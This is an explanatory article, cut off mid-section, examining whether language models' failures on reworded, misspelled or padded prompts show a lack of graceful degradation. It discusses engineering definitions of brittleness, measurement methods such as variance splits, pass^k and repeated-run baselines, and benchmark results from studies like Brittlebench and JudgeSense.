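# Do failures on trivially changed inputs show that general AI does not degrade gracefully?

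## What would it mean for a general AI model to degrade gracefully?

Graceful degradation means that a system's performance falls gradually, and preferably visibly, as conditions move away from the ideal. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance when events test the system's limits. Engineers and safety researchers have applied both terms to elevators, communication networks, power grids and emergency rooms. They now also apply them to general AI models, which are built for open-ended tasks rather than one function. Most of these are large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to act as assistants.

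General AI models can fail when a prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Suppose one customer types "cancel my subscription" to a company's automated assistant and another types "end my plan". Both want the same thing, and a clerk would treat both requests the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives this pair as an example of a rewording that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) must handle if real users are to trust it. Experimenters have caused failures by rewording prompts, misspelling them, padding them with irrelevant text or adding a meaningless string at the end. Older automation often worked well up to some limit and then broke. Whether these failures show that general models share this fault depends on what "degrading gracefully" means and on how much of the change in an answer is due to the change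 in wording.

### Prompts, tokens and chance

A prompt is all the text and other input that a model receives, including the user's message and often the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each one with a number. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling of it may break into several. A typing error that a reader would not notice can therefore give the network a rather different sequence of numbers. Rewording a request can also change most of its tokens while keeping its meaning, as with "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which share little beyond the token for "my".

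The network uses this sequence to compute, for every token on the list, the probability that it comes next. The software then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, though tiny rounding differences can still make two runs diverge.

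The same prompt can produce different answers, so chance alone can look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times in five, whatever the wording. If an experimenter asks once in each of two wordings, one answer will be right and the other wrong about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32), even though the wording has no effect. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency, which is whether an agent does the same thing when it runs the same task again, separately from robustness, which concerns changed conditions.

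A small change in a model's computation can also look like an abrupt failure. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers at temperature zero. If rewording the question lowers the probability of the right answer from 51 to 49 percent, the output switches from right to wrong.

### What engineers meant by it

In fault-tolerant computing, the disturbance is usually a broken part. NIST's glossary uses *fail soft* for a system that shuts down selected non-essential functions when something fails. In *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation*, Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2017) consider programs that cannot return to meeting their whole original specification after a fault, and aim to have them still meet the part of it that matters.

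*Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) scores graceful degradation numerically. A system has *n* components, each of which either works or does not, so there are 2ⁿ combinations of working and failed components. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations in which the system is still useful, divided by *n*. A system that needs all its components scores 0, and one that stays useful as long as any component works scores almost exactly 1. The paper's test case is an elevator. If the dispatcher software fails, the drive controller falls back on stopping at every floor, so passengers still arrive, but later. If the drive motor fails, the elevator cannot move.

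In Shelton and Koopman's model, no single component degrades gracefully. Its usefulness is either 1 or 0, and only the usefulness of the whole system declines by degrees. Similarly, an AI model gets a question with one right answer either right or wrong, so "gradually" can only describe results over many questions, or tasks where partial success counts. Shelton and Koopman also explicitly assume that a failed component goes silent and that the rest of the system can quickly detect this. They set aside components that keep sending well-formed but false information, which is what a language model does when it gives a fluent wrong answer.

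Other work considers disturbances from outside the system, which are closer to a changed prompt. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) borrows terms from materials science to describe how performance changes when an input exceeds its specified tolerance. It calls the level of performance within tolerance hardness and the level outside it ductility, and defines brittleness as the ratio of hardness to ductility. On this definition, a system can become more brittle while improving in ordinary use, so high scores under standard conditions are no evidence against brittleness. The paper's leading example is a high-performing system whose performance drops more steeply than a mediocre system's.

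The psychology and engineering of automation have their own version of this idea, mostly due to David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse when events push a system beyond its boundaries for handling variation. The boundary can be crisp or blurred, and people may understand it well or badly. Woods holds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realize, partly because operators quietly fill the gaps. He calls the opposite of brittleness "graceful extensibility". A system has it if it can bring in new resources and ways of working when surprise events reach its boundary, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty accident. A model whose accuracy fell slowly under bad input would degrade gracefully without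 being gracefully extensible.

### The hope that learning escapes brittleness

The idea that a general system that learns might not break the way specialized programs do is older than language models. In the 1980s, the standard example of a brittle program was the expert system, which applied if-then rules that programmers wrote after consulting specialists. When no rule fitted a case, the program could not give an answer. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, addressed this problem in a 1986 chapter titled "Escaping Brittleness". In *Induction*, Holland and coauthors wrote that general learning systems could learn and perform without the brittleness "characteristic of most expert systems in AI", a passage that Bull and Kovacs quote at the start of their introduction to *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*.

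In a survey of Holland's work, Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe how a learning classifier system keeps a population of if-then rules that compete to act. When a rule earns a reward, it passes some of the credit back to the rules that led to it, and a genetic algorithm recombines successful rules into new ones. Over time the rules form a hierarchy, with general defaults at the bottom and exceptions for particular situations above them. An unfamiliar case that matches no specialized rule can still fall under a default. Holland called competition among rules "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty". He argued from the system's design, and by novelty he meant new situations. He did not claim that two descriptions of the same situation would always trigger the same rule.

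According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, counted graceful degradation among the strengths of such networks. Noisy input or the loss of some units makes a network's response somewhat less accurate but still appropriate, whereas similar damage to a classical computer typically ends in catastrophic failure. Networks have this strength because their knowledge is spread across many connections. If a network has to identify a person from ten features and one feature is wrong, the other nine still favour the right person. But if the wrong feature makes somebody else the better match, the network returns that person instead, and its output may not show how close the two matches were.

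Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave the softness a theoretical basis. Networks satisfy many soft numerical constraints at once and do not interpret hard rules. Smolensky wrote that their behaviour can look as if it followed a rule but will typically deviate from it. This account supports the hope that networks degrade gracefully, but it also gives a reason for doubt. "Two prompts with the same meaning get the same answer" is a hard rule, so a system that works by soft constraints should be expected to follow it only approximately. The encyclopedia entry also reports a later finding from image recognition that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could drastically alter a deep network's classification.

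Today the hope rests mostly on scale, meaning larger models with more data and computing power. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that small networks trained on small datasets pick up superficial or memorized patterns, but that sufficiently hard and varied problems can force a network into real learning. If sensitivity to wording comes from superficial patterns, it should then fade. Branwen's argument is about generalization, however, so applying it to reworded prompts takes a further step. Even the sceptical blog essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, which doubted that scale would bring fundamentally new strengths (a doubt that has not held up well), accepted that scale made existing ones more robust.

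Recent statements are more cautious or more casual. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) asserts in passing that more capable models are generally more robust to variations in the prompt, but adds that they can become over-sensitive to particular phrasings. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave notes that some problems that had resisted a decade of research were solved with more computing power and data, while adversarial examples remain unsolved after some ten thousand papers. He treats the matter as open. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls with size within a series of models, but *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) finds no consistent fall on questions about images. None of these sources argues that scale will remove the sensitivity altogether,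 a claim that people assume more often than they argue for.

In the lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that since 1987 people have played down brittleness on the grounds that the next advance in AI or control theory would escape it. Middlesex University's lecture notes on AI and brittleness also mention the "magic bullets" that AI researchers keep proposing, and contrast brittle programs with people, who "aren't brittle." The failure of past predictions is a reason to be suspicious of new ones, but it cannot settle how a particular new system behaves. The claim that people aren't brittle also needs evidence, since much of the case against general models depends on it.

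### Three claims and one argument

The claim that general models degrade gracefully may mean any of three things. Let *d* be the size of a disturbance to the input, and *P(d)* the share of tasks a model gets right under disturbances of that size.

The small-change claim is that small disturbances cause small losses, so *P(d)* is near *P(0)* when *d* is near zero. The steady-decline claim is that performance falls at a limited rate across the whole range of disturbances, so there is no point at which a slightly larger *d* causes a collapse. Strictly read, the steady-decline claim implies the small-change claim, but the reverse does not hold. A system can handle every small disturbance well and then fail abruptly at a larger one, which is the classic pattern of brittleness. The warning claim is that failure comes with a sign, such as lower stated confidence, a request for clarification or visibly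 garbled output. A system can decline steadily without giving any such sign. If accuracy fell smoothly from 90 to 60 percent while every wrong answer looked exactly like a right one, the decline would show up in aggregate statistics, but someone reading a single answer could not detect it.

Bush and colleagues could measure how far an input exceeded its specified tolerance, but nobody has specified tolerances for English sentences. Rewording "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan" changes many characters but almost none of the meaning, so the size of the disturbance depends on which we measure. It also matters whether *P(d)* is the average over all disturbances of a given size or the result under the most damaging one, because the average can decline gradually even when the worst case is very bad.

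With these distinctions in place, the argument against graceful degradation runs as follows:

1. The changes are trivial: they leave the task and its correct answer as they were.
2. A system that degraded gracefully would be steady under trivial changes.
3. General models are not steady under them.
4. Therefore general models keep hidden sharp edges, places where a small step in the input causes a large loss without warning.

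Premise 3 has a good deal of support, at least in its basic form. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls sensitivity to the prompt well documented. That doesn't establish how large the losses are or which models have them, and a drop of two points in average accuracy would hardly count as a sharp edge.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for the two customers but harder to accept in other cases. An irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem doesn't change the correct answer, but a reader may reasonably suppose that the writer included it for a purpose. A natural check is to give people the same problems. If the added sentences cause them to make mistakes too, the additions are not trivial in the sense the argument needs.

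The most direct objection is to premise 2. Graceful degradation describes what happens as conditions get worse, and a meaning-preserving change does not obviously make them worse. A model that fails on "end my plan" is arguably unreliable in the middle of its normal range rather than degraded. The natural reply is that this distinction doesn't help the customer, and that gradual decline is worth little in a system that is already unreliable before the decline begins. The reply seems right, but it changes the criticism from sudden failure at the limits of the model's competence to scattered failures well within them.

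The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. Together, the premises are evidence against the small-change claim to the extent that the losses are large and exceed what chance would produce. They don't establish whether performance collapses under some larger disturbance, or whether failures come with a warning. Calling the edges "hidden" denies the warning claim, and that denial needs its own evidence.

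These claims need different tests. Comparing a prompt with one reworded or misspelled version can test the small-change claim, provided that repeated runs of the unchanged prompt supply a baseline for chance. To test steady decline, an experimenter has to vary the size of the change, for instance by adding more and more typing errors or irrelevant sentences, and measure how performance falls. An adversarial string, found by searching for inputs that make the model fail, shows that a damaging input exists. This refutes a small-change claim about the worst case, if a string of gibberish counts as a small change, but is little evidence about the average case. None of these designs can test the warning claim if they record only right and wrong answers. That requires a signal alongside each answer, such as the model's stated confidence, and a check on whether the signal separates failures from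 successes, which Rabanser and colleagues measure under the heading of predictability.

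## How is sensitivity to trivial changes measured?

The simplest method is to compare accuracy before and after the change. Rabanser and colleagues run an agent on a set of tasks as first written, run it again on five paraphrases of each task, and compute

min(accuracy on reworded prompts / original accuracy, 1).

An agent that solves 80 percent of the original tasks and 72 percent of the reworded ones scores 0.9, the ratio of the two. The score is capped at 1 so that an agent gets no extra credit when the paraphrases happen to be easier than the originals. The cap also biases averages slightly downward. Even if rewording has no real effect, chance will push the ratio a little above 1 on some benchmarks and a little below 1 on others, and the cap removes only the errors above 1.

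A bigger problem is that gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 90 right each time, but only 82 questions are right in both. The ratio of the two accuracies is 1.0, even though 16 answers changed between right and wrong, 8 in each direction. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025) uses the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt templates, which would be zero here for the same reason. It also measures whether models keep their ranking across templates, but a ranking can stay the same while many individual answers change.

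Counting flips avoids the cancellation, but the count doesn't separate flips caused by the wording from flips caused by chance. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording, would produce about 18 flips in 100 questions by chance, so 16 would be unremarkable. If a model instead always gave the same answer to the same prompt, all 16 would be due to the wording.

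Measured sensitivity also depends on how answers are graded. According to Bellibatlu and coauthors, Hua and colleagues argue that rigid answer matching produces much of the reported sensitivity. For example, a program that accepts only the letter "B" will mark "the second option" wrong. If rewording a question leads the model to write its answer out in words, its score will fall even though it chose the same option.

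### Splitting the variance

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compare the effect of the prompt with the effect of the question's difficulty. They put each question to a model in many versions and score every answer *Y* as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The variance of these scores then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions, computed from each question's average score over its versions. V_prompt is the variance between versions of the same question, averaged over the questions. The brittleness score is V_prompt / Var(Y), the share of the total variance that comes from the prompt.

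Suppose a model gets 80 percent of the questions right in every version and the other 20 percent right in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 90 percent. The two parts are:

- V_item = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.04
- V_prompt = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05

The prompt's share is 0.05 / 0.09, or 56 percent, which sounds alarming even though the model is completely steady on four questions in five.

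A weaker model can get a better score on this measure. If it is unsteady on the same 20 percent of questions, always right on 40 percent and always wrong on 40 percent, its accuracy is 50 percent and its total variance is 0.25. V_prompt is still 0.05, so the prompt's share is only 20 percent. The stronger model's share is higher because it has little other variance. Further improvement barely lowers that share. A model that is always right on 98 percent of questions and right half the time on the rest has 99 percent accuracy and a prompt share of 50.5 percent. A large share at high accuracy may therefore mean only that few errors remain and that most of them occur with some prompts and not others. Romanou and colleagues similarly interpret the high shares they found on two benchmarks as a sign that models have little room left to improve on those tests.

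V_prompt is easier to interpret on its own. Twice V_prompt is the chance that two randomly drawn versions of a question get different marks. That chance is 10 percent for both the 90 percent model and the 50 percent model.

Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not tell variation between wordings from variation between runs. Their full derivation has a third term for run-to-run variance, which they assume is negligible when the model's output is nearly deterministic. When that variance isn't negligible, it is included in V_prompt, so they call V_prompt an upper bound on the effect of wording. In the worked example, the model might be guessing on the hard 20 percent of questions, whatever the wording. The scores would look the same, but the wording would have no effect.

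An experimenter can estimate all three parts with repeated runs, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) does for items, prompt variants and replications. The variants must share the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring, so a "rewording" that also asks for a number instead of a letter would not qualify. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variance between questions from variance between sampled answers, and compares two models by subtracting their scores question by question. The same subtraction works for two wordings of a question, and it removes the difficulty they share.

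### One success in k tries, or k successes

People who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who can run every attempt against a test suite and keep the one that works. But a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by other attempts that would have succeeded. For such tasks, *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

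To estimate either number, an experimenter runs a task *n* times and considers every group of *k* runs. Pass^k is the share of groups that contain only successes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one. With four successes in five runs and *k* = 2, six of the ten pairs contain only successes and all ten contain at least one, so pass^2 is 0.6 and pass@2 is 1. The experimenter then averages over tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as solutions that a model can produce, but not consistently, and warns that pass@k does not predict or limit what further training could achieve.

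Pass^k can fall quickly as *k* grows, even when the error rate is small. If runs were independent and every task had a 97 percent chance of success, an agent would succeed on all 4 runs of a task 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴) and on all 16 runs only 61.4 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). Its pass@4 would be above 99.99 percent. Another agent with the same average accuracy could always succeed on 97 tasks in 100 and always fail on the other three, and its pass^k would stay at 97 percent for any *k*.

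Real agents fail more on some tasks than others, but their results also vary between runs of the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times per model. A program checked whether the right records had changed and nothing else had. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of single attempts and completed 47.5 percent of tasks on all 20 attempts. If every task had carried the same 66.5 percent chance, it would have completed only about 0.03 percent of them all 20 times, so the model must be close to perfect on roughly half of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent. It succeeded at least once on 89.4 percent of tasks but every time on only 10.9 percent, so more than three quarters of the tasks had mixed results.

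In both of these benchmarks the agent talks to a simulated user whose later messages can differ from run to run, so chance in the model and changes in the user's wording can both lower pass^k, and the score doesn't separate the two effects. To test sensitivity to wording, an experimenter can replace the *k* repeats with *k* versions of the prompt. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this with families of four related prompts. The five best models average 85.8 percent when a family counts as correct only if all four answers are correct.

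Rabanser and colleagues also score how consistent an agent's outcomes are when it repeats an unchanged task, regardless of whether it tends to succeed or fail. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and five failures in five give 1, the highest possible score.

### The worst version, and the size of the change

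The accuracy ratio and the variance split average over versions, so they address the average-case form of the small-change claim. To measure the worst case, Romanou and colleagues group their changes by type, such as spelling and spacing errors or characters added around the prompt. Within each group, they record the drop from the original accuracy to the accuracy under the most damaging change, and the difference between the best and worst results.

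This finds the worst change for the benchmark as a whole, which may not be the worst change for each question. In the example with 100 questions and two wordings, accuracy is 90 percent under either wording, so the drop is zero. If a question counts only when the model gets it right in both wordings, the score falls to 82 percent. This stricter score is more relevant to the argument about hidden sharp edges, because it detects questions where a harmless-looking change can make the model fail. But adding versions can lower this score and never raise it, and random variation in the model's answers lowers it too. A model with a 97 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt, whatever the wording, would get all 16 versions of a question right only 61.4 percent of the time. A worst-case score therefore means little unless we know how many versions the experimenter tried and how much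 the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

Testing whether accuracy declines steadily requires a loss curve, which plots accuracy against the size of the change. Romanou and colleagues plotted several by adding more and more typing errors, spaces, line breaks or quotation marks to the prompts. Accuracy fell mostly steadily as they added typing errors, but there were some sharper drops as they added quotation marks.

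A smooth curve of average accuracy can hide abrupt failures on individual questions. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly up to some number of typing errors and never beyond it, and those limits are spread evenly from 1 to 100, average accuracy falls in a straight line, by one point per error, even though the model fails suddenly on every question. Plotting a separate curve for each question, with several runs at each point, would show these sudden failures. The number of errors is also a debatable measure of how much a question has changed. Ten errors in unimportant words may leave its meaning clear, while one error in "greater than" can change it.

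For the warning claim, Rabanser and colleagues ask agents to rate their confidence after each task, then measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well the ratings match the success rate, so that tasks rated at 80 percent succeed 80 percent of the time. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher rating. Only discrimination bears directly on whether the ratings warn of failure. An agent that rates every task at 90 percent and succeeds 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which tasks failed.

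### Separating wording from noise

Most of these measures therefore need a baseline for how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) included one in *JudgeSense*, a study of "judges", language models that grade other text. They gave 25 judges 880 items in four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from one to five, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Only the instruction changed, for example from asking whether a statement is "factually correct" to asking whether it is "accurate".

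Each judge evaluated each item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instruction. The researchers measured how often its verdicts agreed across the two wordings, then subtracted how often they agreed when the wording stayed the same. A negative difference means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. The average differences were −0.181 for coherence, −0.057 for factual accuracy, −0.045 for preference and −0.034 for relevance.

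So wording has an effect beyond chance, though on three of the four tasks the effect is roughly three to six verdicts in a hundred. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat anything under 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. After accounting for how models from the same company tend to behave alike, they found that only coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold. Much of the coherence result comes from its five-point scale, on which a slight shift can turn a 3 into a 4. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, the difference shrank to −0.074. Using two categories can also hide real changes, since a judge that becomes less sure but still answers "yes" counts as stable.

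Raw figures for individual judges can be misleading. On coherence, GLM-5.2 changed 38 percent of its ratings when the instruction changed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 21 percent. When the prompt was identical, GLM-5.2 still changed 33 percent of its ratings, while Haiku changed 0.2 percent. The corrected differences are −0.054 for GLM-5.2 and −0.206 for Haiku. Without the repeated runs, GLM-5.2 would have seemed nearly twice as sensitive to wording as Haiku. All but one of the 25 judges ran at temperature zero, so repeated runs are needed even at that setting.

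GLM-5.2 is not necessarily the steadier of the two, because a judge that often disagrees with itself on the same wording has less agreement to lose when the wording changes. For a yes-or-no verdict, the paper's formula reduces to −(*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of "yes" under the two wordings. If rewording lowers the probability from 51 to 49 percent, the difference on that item is −1 for a judge that always gives its more probable answer, but only −0.0004 for one that draws its answer at random according to those probabilities.

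For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion from a judge's result on a task if its repeated verdicts agree less than 90 percent of the time. This rule excluded 11 of 98 results. They point out that the cutoff favours their largest finding, since the coherence figure would be −0.158 without it. They also ran Haiku inside an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. The agreement between its repeated verdicts on coherence fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent, and the measured effect of wording shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, even though the judge had become less reliable. A figure measured under controlled conditions may not hold for the product in which people use the same model.

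Repeating a test cannot show that two instructions mean the same thing. The first version of JudgeSense, which its authors withdrew, included an instruction to say whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in other instructions. A judge that answered correctly under both instructions was counted as inconsistent. The new version removes such reversals, but nobody has independently rated its forty pairs of instructions for equivalence. Some of the remaining differences in judges' answers may reflect real differences in meaning.

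## How much do wording, spelling and layout change the answers?

Some of the largest recorded swings in accuracy come from models of 2023. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitalization of "Passage:" or the separator between fields. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by up to 76 points between layouts of the same task, but the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts, across models and tasks, was 7.5 points.

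### Four kinds of change

Romanou and colleagues ran a much broader test in the October 2026 version of Brittlebench. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They gave eight models the original questions and then versions with four kinds of change:

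- Word-level changes: typing errors, missing small words such as "of", merged or split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of spaces at random points.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrase: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote the question with new words, with a new sentence structure or without restrictions.

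A change counted as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. Three experts checked samples of the four riskiest changes (typing errors, missing words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 checked a larger sample of 2,400 questions by the same rules and rejected five. It agreed with the experts 94 percent of the time. Three people also rated the paraphrases, and about 98 percent of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

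So the right answer nearly always survived the changes, even though they were large. At the default settings, about half the words in a question get a typing error. Runs of up to ten spaces follow roughly one character in ten, often inside words, so a 200-character question gets about 20 of them. Hardly anyone types like this by accident, so the word-level results are better evidence about heavily damaged text than about ordinary typing mistakes.

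### What the models lost

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the six benchmarks. It includes only the most damaging variant of each kind of change, so a typical variant lowered accuracy less.

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
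| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures describe models from 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both commercial models with stronger ones, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum.

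Paraphrase is the change most like the example of the two customers who want to cancel their subscriptions, and even the worst kind lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by little more than a point. This result may slightly overstate how well the models handle rewording. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's rewrites can standardize the wording of a question and so make it easier, which a hurried person's rewording would not do.

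GPT-5 is the exception, losing between 4.6 and 5.7 points to the three kinds of paraphrase. But it also lost about 4 points each to a persona, an emotional phrase and spaces around punctuation. Similar losses from such different changes suggest a common cause, perhaps in how the model ran with so little reasoning, rather than a particular weakness for paraphrase. The paraphrase loss also varied a lot between benchmarks, and its 95 percent interval, estimated by resampling the six benchmarks, ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

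Claude generally lost more points when the text was more damaged. Spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 0.2 points, merged or split words by 1.9, typing errors by 4.3, missing small words by 4.6 and runs of spaces by 6.5. Extra spaces or line breaks at the ends of the prompt slightly improved its score. At least on average, this looks much like graceful degradation.

The smaller open models seem to lose more accuracy. The paper's headline figure, a fall of about 21 percentage points, comes from adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy fell from 43.5 to 21.9 percent, about what random guessing would score. The quotation marks are a smaller change than errors in half the words, but they lowered this model's accuracy more than twice as much. For Llama-3.1-8B, how big a change looks to a reader is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model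 loses.

Romanou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Performance fell steadily as typing errors increased, but added spaces and line breaks often made little difference, however many there were. The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with two changes applied in sequence. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than any single change did. The order of the changes also mattered, and the second rarely repaired the damage from the first. These results are evidence against steady decline, at least for that model.

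Writing out the reasoning before answering helped only a little. The researchers tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with three of the most damaging word-level changes. The changes lowered its accuracy from 92.0 to 89.2 percent without written reasoning and from 93.0 to 90.6 percent with it, so reasoning reduced the loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning as slightly worse when the question was changed.

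Two further benchmarks asked for free-form output. One of them, HumanEval, tests short programs by running them. Word-level changes cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6 to 1.8 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. The models often had the right logic but copied the broken words into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so these drops may not show the total collapse that critics have in mind. A space inside a name can break a program even though it is trivial in an English sentence. Premise 1 of the argument is therefore weak here, although a good programmer would have repaired the names.

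Results were less consistent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1 to 20.5 percent but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's by only 4.5 points, and added context raised the Llama model's score by nearly 12 points.

### When the grader is too rigid

Some of these losses may come from the grading, as *Flaw or Artifact?* argues for reworded prompts in general. In one common method of scoring multiple-choice questions, a program looks up the probability of each option, such as "A" or "B", as the continuation of the prompt and records the most probable as the model's choice. The model never writes an answer. If a template leads the model to begin its reply with "The correct answer is", every letter has a tiny probability as the first token, and the highest-ranked letter may have little to do with the answer the model would go on to give. Changing the template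 can therefore change the recorded choices even when the model's written answers stay the same.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the accuracy of Google's small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent under this kind of scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to compare the written answers with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

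This result doesn't require an AI judge. On MATH, where the grading program could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, fixed rules gave results about as stable as the judge's. JudgeSense measured how sensitive AI judges are to their instructions, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also examines this. That sensitivity is a minor worry here because comparing an answer with a known solution is easy, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge.

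The paper's own human check shows a more serious limit. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 73 percent of the questions. At least one template changed the result on the remaining 27 percent, and on GPQA that share was 48 percent. Hua and colleagues read this as high agreement, and they have a good case for average accuracy. But even a question whose result changes under only one template in twelve matters to someone worried that small changes can cause unexpected failures. The models always took the most probable token, so chance probably explains few of these changes, though nobody repeated the identical prompts to check.

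The twelve templates varied the instructions and the answer format, not the spelling or padding, so the results don't transfer directly to Brittlebench. The scoring objection still partly applies to Brittlebench, because Romanou and colleagues let models reason freely but counted a correct letter only if it was inside a required answer tag. With a few worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 33.1 to 10.7 percent. Random guessing would score 20 to 25 percent, and confusion alone would not push the model so far below that, so it must often have failed to give a letter that the scoring program could read.

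The mathematics scores raise a similar doubt. In Brittlebench, Llama-3.3-70B got only 53.8 percent of the original GSM8K problems right. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 82 percent on the same benchmark for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The two set-ups differ in more than scoring, but a grader that misses correct answers would explain why the larger model did so badly and why adding context seemed to improve its mathematics.

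Unreadable answers explain less of Claude's loss. The analysis of written reasoning left out every answer the program couldn't read, and Claude without reasoning still lost 2.8 points. In the main results, the same three changes lowered its score by 5.1 points on average. Part of the difference comes from weighting, since the main results count all six benchmarks equally, while the reasoning analysis pools all the questions, most of which come from MMLU. So unreadable answers may account for some of Claude's loss, but a loss of two or three points seems to be real.

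### Stable decisions in broken formats

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) separated the models' decisions from the format of their answers. The study asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and to reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. It worded the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times.

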